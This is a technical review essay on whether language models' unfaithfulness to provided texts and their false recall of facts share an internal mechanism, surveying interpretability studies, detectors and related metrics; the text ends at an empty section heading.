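# Do unfaithfulness to a provided text and false recall of facts share a mechanism in language models?

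## Two kinds of wrong answer, and what it would mean for them to share a mechanism

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of writing stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can state from those weights alone. Most practical uses add a second source. For example, a user pastes in a contract and asks about the notice period, or a search system fetches a few web pages and places them before the question. The model should then answer from that text.

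A model asked for a fact without a text to consult may say something false about the world. When it is given a text, it may contradict the text, ignore it, or add things the text does not contain. People call both failures "hallucination", a name that suggests they share a cause. If the same internal mechanism produces both, a single detector, intervention on the model's internals, or course of training might deal with both. Otherwise, progress on one failure may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

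### One question in four settings

"What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?" The answer is Ukraine. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, used this question to show how the same words can call for different answers depending on what stands in front of them:

- (a) No passage. The model has to answer from memory. This is a closed-book question.
- (b) A passage that agrees with memory. It lists seven neighbours of Ukraine, with Belarus and Romania among them.
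- (c) A passage that contradicts memory. It is the same text with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine". Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.
- (d) A passage that lacks the answer. It is a few lines about the Ramayana, the Indian epic.

The table sorts some possible answers. It assumes that the model has instructions to rely on the passage whenever there is one, and that it has correctly memorized Ukraine as the answer. Moldova is a plausible wrong answer because it borders Romania but not Belarus. The last column covers abstention, which means answering that one does not know or that the text does not contain the answer.

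| Setting | "Ukraine" | "Brazil" | "Moldova" | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No passage | true | false recall | false recall | no false statement, but no answer |
| (b) Passage agrees | faithful, true | unfaithful, false | unfaithful, false | needless |
| (c) Passage conflicts | unfaithful, true | faithful, false | unfaithful, false | needless |
| (d) Passage lacks the answer | unfaithful, true | unfaithful, false | unfaithful, false | right |

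False recall is a wrong statement about the world, made without any text to rely on, so it belongs only to the closed-book row. A context-unfaithful answer contradicts, ignores or goes beyond a text that the model was told to rely on, so it can occur only when there is a passage. In a knowledge conflict, an answer can be faithful but false, like "Brazil", or unfaithful but true, like "Ukraine".

Models do make more errors when faced with conflicts of this kind. Aharoni and colleagues built 1,365 test questions by replacing the answer throughout each passage with another name of the same type. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way to answer from passages, gave the passage's answer 79.3% of the time with the original texts and 66.8% with the altered ones. Memory is the most obvious explanation, though some of the drop may come from the oddness of a text in which Brazil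 borders Poland.

When the passage agrees with the model's memory, a correct answer is little evidence of which one the model used. "Ukraine" is right whether the model took it from the text or from its weights. Many experiments in this area therefore use passages that conflict with the model's memory, even though such conflicts are artificial.

The cases in the table are harder to separate if the model's memory is wrong. Suppose its stored answer is Moldova, and it still answers "Moldova" when shown the true passage about Ukraine. That answer involves both a fault in memory and a failure to follow the text, and it would be hard to say which caused it.

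Whether the answer in the row with the Ramayana passage counts as an error depends heavily on what the user wants. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out eleven types of error and count unsupported additions as errors only where the task requires strict adherence to the text. Someone who pasted in the Ramayana by accident would welcome the answer "Ukraine", but someone asking what a contract contains would not want a plausible clause from a different contract.

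### Why the usual labels do not line up

Researchers already use two pairs of labels for these errors, intrinsic versus extrinsic hallucination and faithfulness versus factuality. The two pairs are not equivalent, though they are easy to confuse, and different papers can label the same answer differently.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sorted errors by where the wrong material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from outside. By this definition, "Ukraine" is extrinsic when the passage has been altered to be about Brazil, because the altered text never mentions Ukraine. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, instead call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it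 cannot be checked against the source. By their definition, "Ukraine" is intrinsic because it contradicts the answer in the passage, but it becomes extrinsic if the text given with the question is the Ramayana. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, however, count anything that goes beyond the input as intrinsic.

With no passage at all, one might expect these labels not to apply. Ji and colleagues observed that work on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes a closed-book "Moldova" intrinsic. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, which makes the same "Moldova" extrinsic. (Ziwei Ji is an author of both papers.)

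Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which, asked about the latest Summer Olympics, answers Tokyo. After the Paris games of 2024 that answer is false, but they do not call it a hallucination, since it matches what the model learned. It is still false recall as the term is used here, even though the model accurately recalled its training data, which had gone out of date. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data also recalls accurately but answers falsely. Research into the mechanism behind false recall should separate both cases from those where the training data held the right answer and the model failed to produce it.

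The second pair of labels is also problematic because faithfulness errors include more than misreporting a provided text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) defines a factuality error as output that conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, and a faithfulness error as output that departs from the user's instructions, the provided context, or its own logic. A model therefore commits a faithfulness error if it answers a question when the user asked for a translation, or if it gets from 2x = 8 to x = 3. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) adds that factuality errors may be intrinsic or extrinsic, so the two pairs of labels do not divide errors in the same way.

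Hajji and colleagues argue that the factuality/faithfulness split confuses the source of an error with the criterion for judging it, so that any true answer passes as faithful. Their example is a model that correctly answers 1998 when the passage says Google was founded in 2001. The criticism seems fair for loose uses of the terms but not for the definitions, since Maynez and colleagues had already counted outputs that were unfaithful and true. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that 7.8% of the best system's summaries departed from the article but were correct. Of the summaries written by journalists, 76.9% contained something the article did not support, mostly background knowledge, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be true. By contrast, more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations, meaning additions the article did not support, were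 false, so unfaithfulness and factual error usually occurred together in that sample.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose a single definition to cover all of this in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. An evaluation must specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see of it) and a conflict policy (which source takes priority when sources disagree). An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. If a model is given the Brazil passage and answers "Ukraine", the answer is a hallucination under a policy that gives the passage priority, but correct under one that gives the real world priority. The definition also explains how a model can improve on tests of faithful summarizing while getting worse on tests of factual accuracy, since the two kinds of test use different reference worlds.

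This works well as a rule for marking answers, but it does not show that the errors have one cause, even though Liu and colleagues describe hallucination in general as inaccurate internal world modelling. Their formal test applies only to the claims in the output. A model that answers "Ukraine" against the Brazil passage might represent both the passage and the map of Europe accurately and still fail the test. "Context-unfaithful" and "false recall" are safer terms here because using them doesn't require a view about what happened inside the model.

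### Where an answer comes from inside the model

The usual design for a language model is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token's position is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

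x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part adds its output to the running total, so researchers can split the final total into the contributions of individual parts.

The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it carries over from them. The MLP sublayer, also called the feed-forward network or FFN, transforms each token's vector without access to the other tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the MLP is commonly thought of as a store of keys and values, in which a pattern in the incoming vector (the key) triggers a learned addition to the stream (the value).

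This suggests a picture of the knowledge conflict that is simple, and may well be too simple. "Brazil" appears only in the passage, so attention heads must carry it to the position where the model produces the answer. "Ukraine" appears nowhere in the input, so it must come from the weights, and the MLP sublayers are a natural place to look for it. But attention heads have weights too, and the MLP sublayers transform whatever the heads deliver.

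After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The final position matters because only it has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. If "Ukraine" scores 2 points above "Brazil", it is about 7.4 times as likely. Researchers can also apply the same matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to see at what depth one candidate answer overtakes another. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) uses this technique, called the logit lens, to inspect how a model handles facts and counterfactual statements.

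A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "this answer is wrong", from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input. According to *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a successful linear probe shows that the information is linearly accessible at that place in the model. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the information.

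To settle it, researchers interfere with the computation. Ablation removes a component's output to see what depends on it. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. One could record the output of a few heads while the model processes the Brazil passage, insert it at the same place during a run on the Ukraine passage, and check whether the answer flips. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour in some direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all three as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution". Heads that are crucial when there is a passage to copy from may be inactive on closed-book questions, so an experiment in one setting doesn't show what happens in the other.

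Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. This happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a direction in activation space that is nearly perpendicular to the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature and often matches a recognisable concept, but the match is a hypothesis until intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

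Studies of detectors mostly report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. If a detector scores two errors at 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct answers at 0.5 and 0.1, the error has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct answers higher than errors, which can easily happen when researchers train it on one kind of error and test it on another.

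### Three things that "sharing a mechanism" could mean

In the strictest sense, sharing a mechanism means that the same attention heads or MLP sublayers produce both the context-unfaithful answer and the false recall. Researchers test for this by patching or ablating the same components in both settings. Some overlap is guaranteed, because every answer passes through the same final matrix and enough damage to any layer ruins all answers. The claim is informative only if the shared components matter more for both kinds of error than for correct answers.

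A weaker meaning is a shared signal, where some direction or feature in the activations accompanies both errors, so a probe trained on one kind also detects the other. This could be a coincidence, because if both sets of errors happen to involve obscure names, the probe may have learned to recognise those names rather than the errors.

Last, the two errors may share a remedy, a single change that reduces both. Developers care most about this kind of sharing, but it is the least informative about what happens inside the model.

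A hypothetical model with two unrelated faults shows how errors can share a signal and a remedy without sharing a faulty component. One of its MLP sublayers stores the borders of eastern Europe inaccurately, so the model slightly favours "Moldova" over "Ukraine" on the closed-book question. It also has a head that should copy the subject of a sentence but spreads its attention over the whole list of neighbours, so "Moldova" narrowly beats "Brazil" when the model is given the Brazil passage. Repairing either component would leave the other error in place. Yet the top two candidates are nearly level in both settings, so a probe that measures the gap between their logits would flag both errors. A rule that makes the model abstain whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.6 could also stop both.

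Abstention is the realistic version of this. Bang and colleagues point out that refusing when uncertain prevents hallucinated content but adds no factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues make the same point with a web agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted. A model that declines every question commits neither kind of error. Evidence that one remedy reduces both kinds of error is therefore weak unless the experimenter also reports how many correct answers the model still gives.

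Even if the two errors share components, one fix also may not correct both. Suppose one group of attention heads controls how much the model relies on the passage rather than its memory, and a researcher steers the model towards the passage. With the Brazil text, the model now answers "Brazil" instead of "Ukraine", which is faithful to the text. A closed-book question has no passage, so the steering does not reduce false recall. If the user wanted the truth about the world and the retrieved page was wrong, the model now repeats the page's mistake.

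There are four main positions on how the two failures are related. The first is that they have separate mechanisms, because recalling a fact and copying one from a text use different parts of the network. The second is that both come from a tendency to comply with whatever the request seems to demand, together with strong prior associations that crowd out the right answer. The third, more modest position is that recall and copying are separate but share a final step, where the model either answers or abstains. The fourth is that wrong answers should be classified by whether the model had the relevant knowledge and how certain it was, rather than by whether the error was in using a passage or recalling from memory.

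## The case for separate mechanisms: recalling a fact and copying one use different parts

If a model uses one set of components to recall facts and another to copy them from a provided text, a fault in either set should leave the other working. The model could then misquote a contract it was given while still recalling facts accurately, or the reverse.

There is good evidence that language models use largely separate parts to recall a fact and to copy one from a provided text, but the evidence that unfaithful answers come from an imbalance between the two is considerably weaker.

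### How a model recalls a fact

Much of the research on recall uses prompts that name a subject and a relation and leave the model to supply the attribute. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the model should continue with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced about 1,200 such prompts through each of two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and they describe three steps:

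1. Enrichment. The early MLP sublayers add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, here "Music".
2. Relation transfer. Attention heads bring the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Extraction. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched subject.

Geva and colleagues observed the enrichment by applying the logit lens at the subject's last token and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the average of the subject's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. They then cancelled the updates from ten consecutive layers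 at a time and found that the early MLP sublayers supplied most of the enrichment.

They also blocked the last token from attending to chosen words, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before the subject's attributes do.

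This account revised that of Meng and colleagues (2022), who had located facts in the MLP sublayers of the middle layers by corrupting the input and checking which internal vectors restored the original answer. Geva and colleagues gave a larger role to the lower MLP sublayers and to attention heads, whose weights often encode mappings from subjects to attributes. They observed attention heads extracting the attribute in about 70% of predictions.

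*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) later split each attention head's contribution to the answer according to the words it came from, and found "mixed" heads that draw on both the subject and the relation. It also found that some information about the subject had already spread to the relation's words before the last token attended to them. The general order of the steps still looks right, but the steps overlap, and both attention heads and MLP sublayers store knowledge.

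### Recall can fail at enrichment or at extraction

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the step that fails when a model recalls a fact falsely, which a study of correct answers cannot show. They drew on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries to test Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters and answered 50%, 25% and 27% correctly, respectively.

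For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and checked how highly the right answer ranked. If it did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2) in any layer, they called the error an enrichment failure, because the model had not retrieved the fact. If it did, they called the error an extraction failure, because the model had retrieved the right answer but failed to select it.

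| Model | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The errors also differ in ways we can observe without looking inside the model. Enrichment failures tend to involve little-known subjects and often produce nonsensical answers. In extraction failures, the subject is often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

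Yu and colleagues supported the distinction with activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer. Then they patched in single activations from the corrected run to see which reduced the error. The lower MLP sublayers mattered most for enrichment failures and the upper attention layers for extraction failures.

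The exact percentages depend on the choice of a 1% cut-off. The categories also overlap, since attention fails to single out the right answer in both. When enrichment has failed, there is little for attention to select. Still, false recall seems to have at least two sources, and most of Llama-2's came from attention heads selecting the wrong candidate from those the model had already retrieved. This is a problem for the simplest version of the separation argument, in which MLP sublayers handle recall and attention heads handle reading the provided text.

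### How a model copies an answer from a passage

The simplest kind of attention head that copies from a text is the induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next. For example, if a contract says "notice period: ninety days" and the model has just written "notice period:", an induction head would make "ninety" more likely to come next.

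Retrieval heads do similar work over long documents. Wu and colleagues, who named them, hid a short answer (the "needle") among many irrelevant passages and asked the model a question about it. They scored each head by the share of the needle's tokens it copied into the output, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains. Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

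That scoring rule rewards literal copying and misses heads that retrieve by meaning. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and yet write "Yuki". Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore scored heads by what they write. A head's contribution from token j to the logit of answer y is

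φ = a_j × (u_y · W v_j)

Here a_j is the head's attention to token j, W v_j is the vector the head writes from that token, and u_y is the answer's row in the output matrix. A head scores highly if its contributions come from the needle rather than the rest of the text.

Gema and colleagues then disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by substituting an average vector for the one that determines where each head attends. On questions that require this kind of inference from a long text, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000, on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap was 0.292 after disabling 50 heads picked by Wu and colleagues' rule, and disabling random heads made little difference. Disabling the top-scoring heads also reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on a separate test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs.

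Yet the damaged model did about as well as before at naming a city's country, answering 100 popular trivia questions, and adding and subtracting. Five other models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, showed a broadly similar pattern.

This is the strongest evidence for separate routes, because a model that could no longer use the passage could still answer from memory. However, the memory questions were easy ("Who is the mother of Jesus?"). Strongly stored facts may survive damage that would cause errors on weakly stored ones, which are most at risk of false recall.

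A more demanding test removes parts of each route and measures both abilities. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, did this in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, at 7 to 9 billion parameters. They traced each answer back through the network to estimate how much every head had contributed to it. They did so once for questions with an altered passage, where the model gave the passage's answer, and once for closed-book questions that it answered correctly. Each head's score is the difference:

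D = (average contribution with the altered passage) − (average contribution with no passage)

The 100 heads with the highest scores are called "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are called "parametric heads". Each group makes up roughly 10–15% of the model's heads. In Llama 3.1, removing 20 heads from the group that mattered for a task cut performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the task and data, and removing all 100 cut it by 44% to 69%. Removing the heads also hurt performance on a second set of questions that wasn't used to choose them.

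Removing parametric heads hardly affected answers from a passage, and slightly improved them when the passage contradicted the model's memory. But removing in-context heads also noticeably hurt closed-book answers, which the model gives without a passage.

Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that this is because some in-context heads process the question. They recorded the output of 40 such "task heads" while Llama 3.1 read a biography followed by a question such as "At which date was he born?". They then inserted that output into a run on a different person's biography with no question. The model answered as if it had been asked the question, scoring 94.75 out of 100, compared with 18.00 when they used random heads. The model must also interpret questions asked without a passage, so damage to these heads would affect both recalled and copied answers.

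They also took the output of parametric heads from a statement about one person and inserted it into a question about another. The model then gave the first person's details fairly often (a score of 38.84, against 6.68 for random heads). This supports Geva and colleagues' finding that heads take part in recall.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports key differences between the components a model uses when it takes its answer from the text and those it uses when it ignores the text and answers from memory. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gave models worked examples of two kinds of task, recalling facts and understanding a text. The most influential heads differed between the two in every model except a Mamba model, which is not a transformer.

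### ReDeEP: unfaithful answers as an imbalance between the routes

The experiments above show what models need to answer correctly. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to explain unfaithful answers by the two routes. It examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search system fetches, and covers only cases where the documents were accurate and relevant. Its main data came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts in which human annotators marked the unsupported statements.

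Their first measure, the external context score, estimates how much the model uses the documents. For each attention head and each token that the model writes, it works as follows:

1. Take the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most.
2. Average those tokens' vectors from the model's last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer vector of the token being written.

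The second measure, the parametric knowledge score, estimates how much an MLP sublayer adds from memory. The logit lens turns the residual stream just before and just after the sublayer into two probability distributions over the vocabulary. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical.

In Llama-2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, whose weights raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). Parametric knowledge scores were higher on unfaithful answers, mainly in the later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that unfaithful answers occur when copying heads contribute too little and late MLP sublayers add too much.

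They checked this by scrambling the attention of 32 copying heads, or multiplying the output of five late MLP sublayers by ten. Both interventions reduced the likelihood of faithful answers more than the same treatment of nearby components did. Faithful answers therefore depend on these components, but this doesn't show that ordinary unfaithful answers arise because the same components malfunction.

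The detector combines the two scores:

H = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

The sums cover a few selected MLP sublayers and copying heads. A high H predicts an unfaithful answer. A second version compares chunks of the answer with chunks of the documents, rather than working token by token. The table compares the chunk version's AUROC on RAGTruth with that of the best competing method Sun and colleagues tested.

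| Model | Memory score only | Context score only | Both | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

The two scores together beat either one alone, which fits the idea of an imbalance. But the margin over other methods is small, and how much each score contributes varies. On a second dataset, Dolly, the memory score alone reached 0.733 for Llama-3 8B, and adding the context score raised this only to 0.735. Sun and colleagues also chose the components separately for each model and dataset. The token version for Llama-3 8B on RAGTruth used 30 of the model's 32 MLP sublayers, so in that case the detector did not single out a few late layers that inject memory.

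A deeper problem is that the context score can fall whatever caused the unfaithful answer. It compares the documents' final vectors with the final vector of the token the model is writing, and an answer that departs from a document will tend to have a vector unlike the document's. That may be why nearly every head scored lower on unfaithful answers, including heads that have little to do with copying.

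The memory score measures how much an MLP sublayer changes the prediction, but not in which direction. Suppose the passage's answer is "Brazil", and a sublayer lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0.3 while raising that of "Ukraine" from 0.3 to 0.7. A sublayer that makes the reverse change, strengthening the passage's answer, gets exactly the same score. A high score therefore doesn't show that the sublayer added a stored fact.

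One of Sun and colleagues' own results also complicates the idea that the copying heads are weak. In 77.5% of the unfaithful answers they checked, the part of the document that received the most attention was the relevant one, as judged by GPT-4o. So the model had usually found the right place in the text, and the information got lost afterwards. They suggest that other heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, but they didn't test this.

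Sun and colleagues based their repair, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), on this diagnosis. While the model writes, AARF computes H for each token. If H exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and that of the selected MLP sublayers by a number below 1. The multipliers were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the answers with and without AARF, and conclude that it reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent".

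That is encouraging, but the intervention could work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Amplifying the copying heads makes the text's answer more likely whether the original problem was weak copying, strong memory, or suppression by other heads.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's two-score scheme but bases both scores on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Small probes estimate this from the model's internal vectors, so the model needn't produce the extra answers. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3–10% over ReDeEP. If uncertainty estimates work better, ReDeEP may have succeeded partly by detecting the model's uncertainty, which can also arise on closed-book questions, rather than a conflict between text and memory.

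### FACTUM: citation errors as a failure of coordination

According to ReDeEP, strong MLP contributions are a warning sign of unfaithfulness. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a narrower kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model cites a document that does not support its sentence. The models in the study wrote reports from up to 15 documents and attached a source number to each sentence. In one example, a model correctly gives the standard dose of a drug as 100 mg but cites a document that says 10 mg.

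They object that ReDeEP's context score mixes attention to the documents with attention to instructions and to the first token of the input, although Sun and colleagues' formula does restrict it to the retrieved text. Their objection to the logit lens, that it reads intermediate layers unreliably, is stronger. They propose four scores, computed at the token where the model writes the source number:

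- Contextual alignment is the similarity between that token's final vector and an average of the documents' vectors, weighted by attention.
- Attention sink use is the share of attention that goes to the first token of the input. Dassen and colleagues hypothesize that the model uses this token to combine information before it answers.
- Parametric force is the length of the vector that the MLP sublayer adds to the residual stream.
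- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between what the attention step adds and what the MLP sublayer adds. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they oppose each other.

In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all four scores were higher for correct citations. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the two routes, reading and recalling, reinforcing each other. In an 8-billion-parameter model, correct citations still had higher parametric force and sink use, but contextual alignment became inconsistent and pathway alignment was lower in their best detector. They think the two routes contribute different information in the larger model instead of agreeing. On this view, a citation is wrong when reading and recalling are poorly coordinated, and what counts as good coordination changes with model size.

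The detector did reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.715 on the smaller model and 0.737 on the larger. ReDeEP's scores, recomputed for this task, reached only 0.536 to 0.613 on the larger model, an early sign that a detector built on one dataset may not work on another. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty over its own tokens reached 0.671 without any training.

There is much less evidence for the claim about scale. It comes from comparing two models, which produced 93 and 107 wrong citations. Dassen and colleagues trained three types of classifier, and the larger model's correct citations showed lower pathway alignment in only one of them. In the other two, alignment was higher, as in the smaller model. The researchers also used all of the smaller model's components but only the most predictive quarter of the larger model's, which could explain part of the contrast.

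The finding about parametric force is more reliable, since it held in both models, but its name is misleading. A model can't have memorized that a particular claim appears in document 1 of a set it has just received, so what the MLP sublayers add when it writes "1" can't simply be a stored answer. They may be processing information from the attention heads. This also makes the conflict with ReDeEP less stark, because the two studies measured different quantities on different kinds of error. But both treat MLP activity as a measure of memory, and that assumption looks wrong here.

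### Do separate routes mean separate causes?

Even if recall and copying used entirely different components, their errors could still share an earlier cause, such as a misreading of the question. When asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania, a model that misses "both" and looks only for a neighbour of Romania may answer "Moldova" from memory, or copy it from a passage that lists it. Kahardipraja and colleagues' task heads give this possibility some empirical support, since the same heads help to interpret the question with or without a passage.

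Ablation cannot rule out a shared cause for the two kinds of error. Disabling 50 heads shows what happens to a model without them, but a model in ordinary use has all its heads. Its errors come from working components, perhaps because the input is unusual or two candidate answers score almost equally. To show that the causes differ, a study would have to collect naturally occurring errors of both kinds from one model, find the activations that correct each kind, and check whether they lie in the same places. Yu and colleagues did this only for false recall. Sun and colleagues studied unfaithful answers but not closed-book ones.

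A model also uses both recall and copying whenever it has to understand what it reads. Suppose a contract gives a notice period of "a fortnight" and a user asks how many days that is. A model whose weights wrongly associate "fortnight" with ten days will misreport the contract, and it will also give the wrong answer when asked how long a fortnight is without any text provided. Better copying would not fix either error, because both come from the same stored mistake.

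A defender of separate mechanisms could reply that this is a recall error that occurs during a reading task. That seems right, but it means that some answers that are unfaithful to the provided text have the same cause as false recall, which the strict version of the position denies.

Experiments also suggest that both MLP sublayers and attention heads help a model use a provided text. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removed the most relevant sentence from a model's input and measured which components' outputs changed. The middle and upper MLP sublayers contributed significantly, along with attention heads in the upper layers. So turning down MLP sublayers to suppress memory, as AARF does, risks weakening the model's use of the text.

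The case for separate mechanisms is strongest when the model must copy a name word for word, or when it is asked for an obscure fact it never stored. The case is weakest for extraction failures, where the model has stored the right answer but gives a more strongly associated one instead, because such an association could also override an answer supplied by a passage.

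## The case for a common cause: compliance and strong prior associations

False recall and answers that are unfaithful to a provided text may both come from strong associations learned in training. Another possible common cause is excessive compliance, in which a model gives whatever answer a request seems to call for.

Neither compliance nor strong prior associations has yet been shown to be a common cause of the two failures. The evidence for compliance is a set of neurons that are more active during false recall, but amplifying them makes a model follow a misleading passage more closely, which is the opposite of unfaithfulness. Strong prior associations could in principle cause both failures, but they seem to explain only a minority of errors on ordinary trivia questions.

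### How to find an H-neuron

An MLP sublayer first turns a token's vector into a much longer list of numbers, in which each position is a neuron. It then multiplies each neuron's number, called its activation, by that neuron's fixed vector and adds up the results.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity differs between false and correct recall. They measured how much each neuron contributes with a score called CETT:

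CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here z_j is the activation of neuron j, w_j is its fixed output vector, h is the whole output of the sublayer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If one neuron contributes a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10, its CETT is 0.02. The score ignores direction, so a neuron that makes the right answer more likely can score as highly as one that makes it less likely.

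They selected the neurons as follows:

1. The model answers each question in TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, ten times with some randomness. Keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong.
2. GPT-4o marks the words that state the answer. Average each neuron's CETT over those words, and separately over the rest of the response.
3. Train a logistic regression to separate the answer words of wrong responses from the answer words of correct responses and from the filler in both.

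The regression gives each neuron a weight θ_j, and its training includes a penalty of λ × (sum of all |θ_j|). Because every non-zero weight adds to the penalty, most weights end up at exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, H-neurons made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all MLP neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 35 out of 348,160.

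The table gives the range of detection accuracy across the six models, alongside results for a classifier that uses the same number of random neurons. Half the answers in each test set were wrong.

| Questions | Random neurons | H-neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 56.1–68.4% | 70.1–83.6% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 53.0–59.7% | 63.3–71.5% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 52.8–66.9% | 66.0–75.5% |
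| NonExist (invented things) | 50.6–80.9% | 43.1–96.7% |

A very small number of neurons therefore carries a usable signal of false recall, although for Llama 3.1 8B this signal failed on questions about invented things. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) found the same kind of signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but did not test whether the neurons cause errors.

It is less clear what the signal is. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably more obscure than those it always gets right, so some H-neurons may respond to unfamiliar subjects rather than to errors. All four tests were closed-book, so they provide no evidence about answers that depart from a provided text.

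### What happens when researchers turn the neurons up or down

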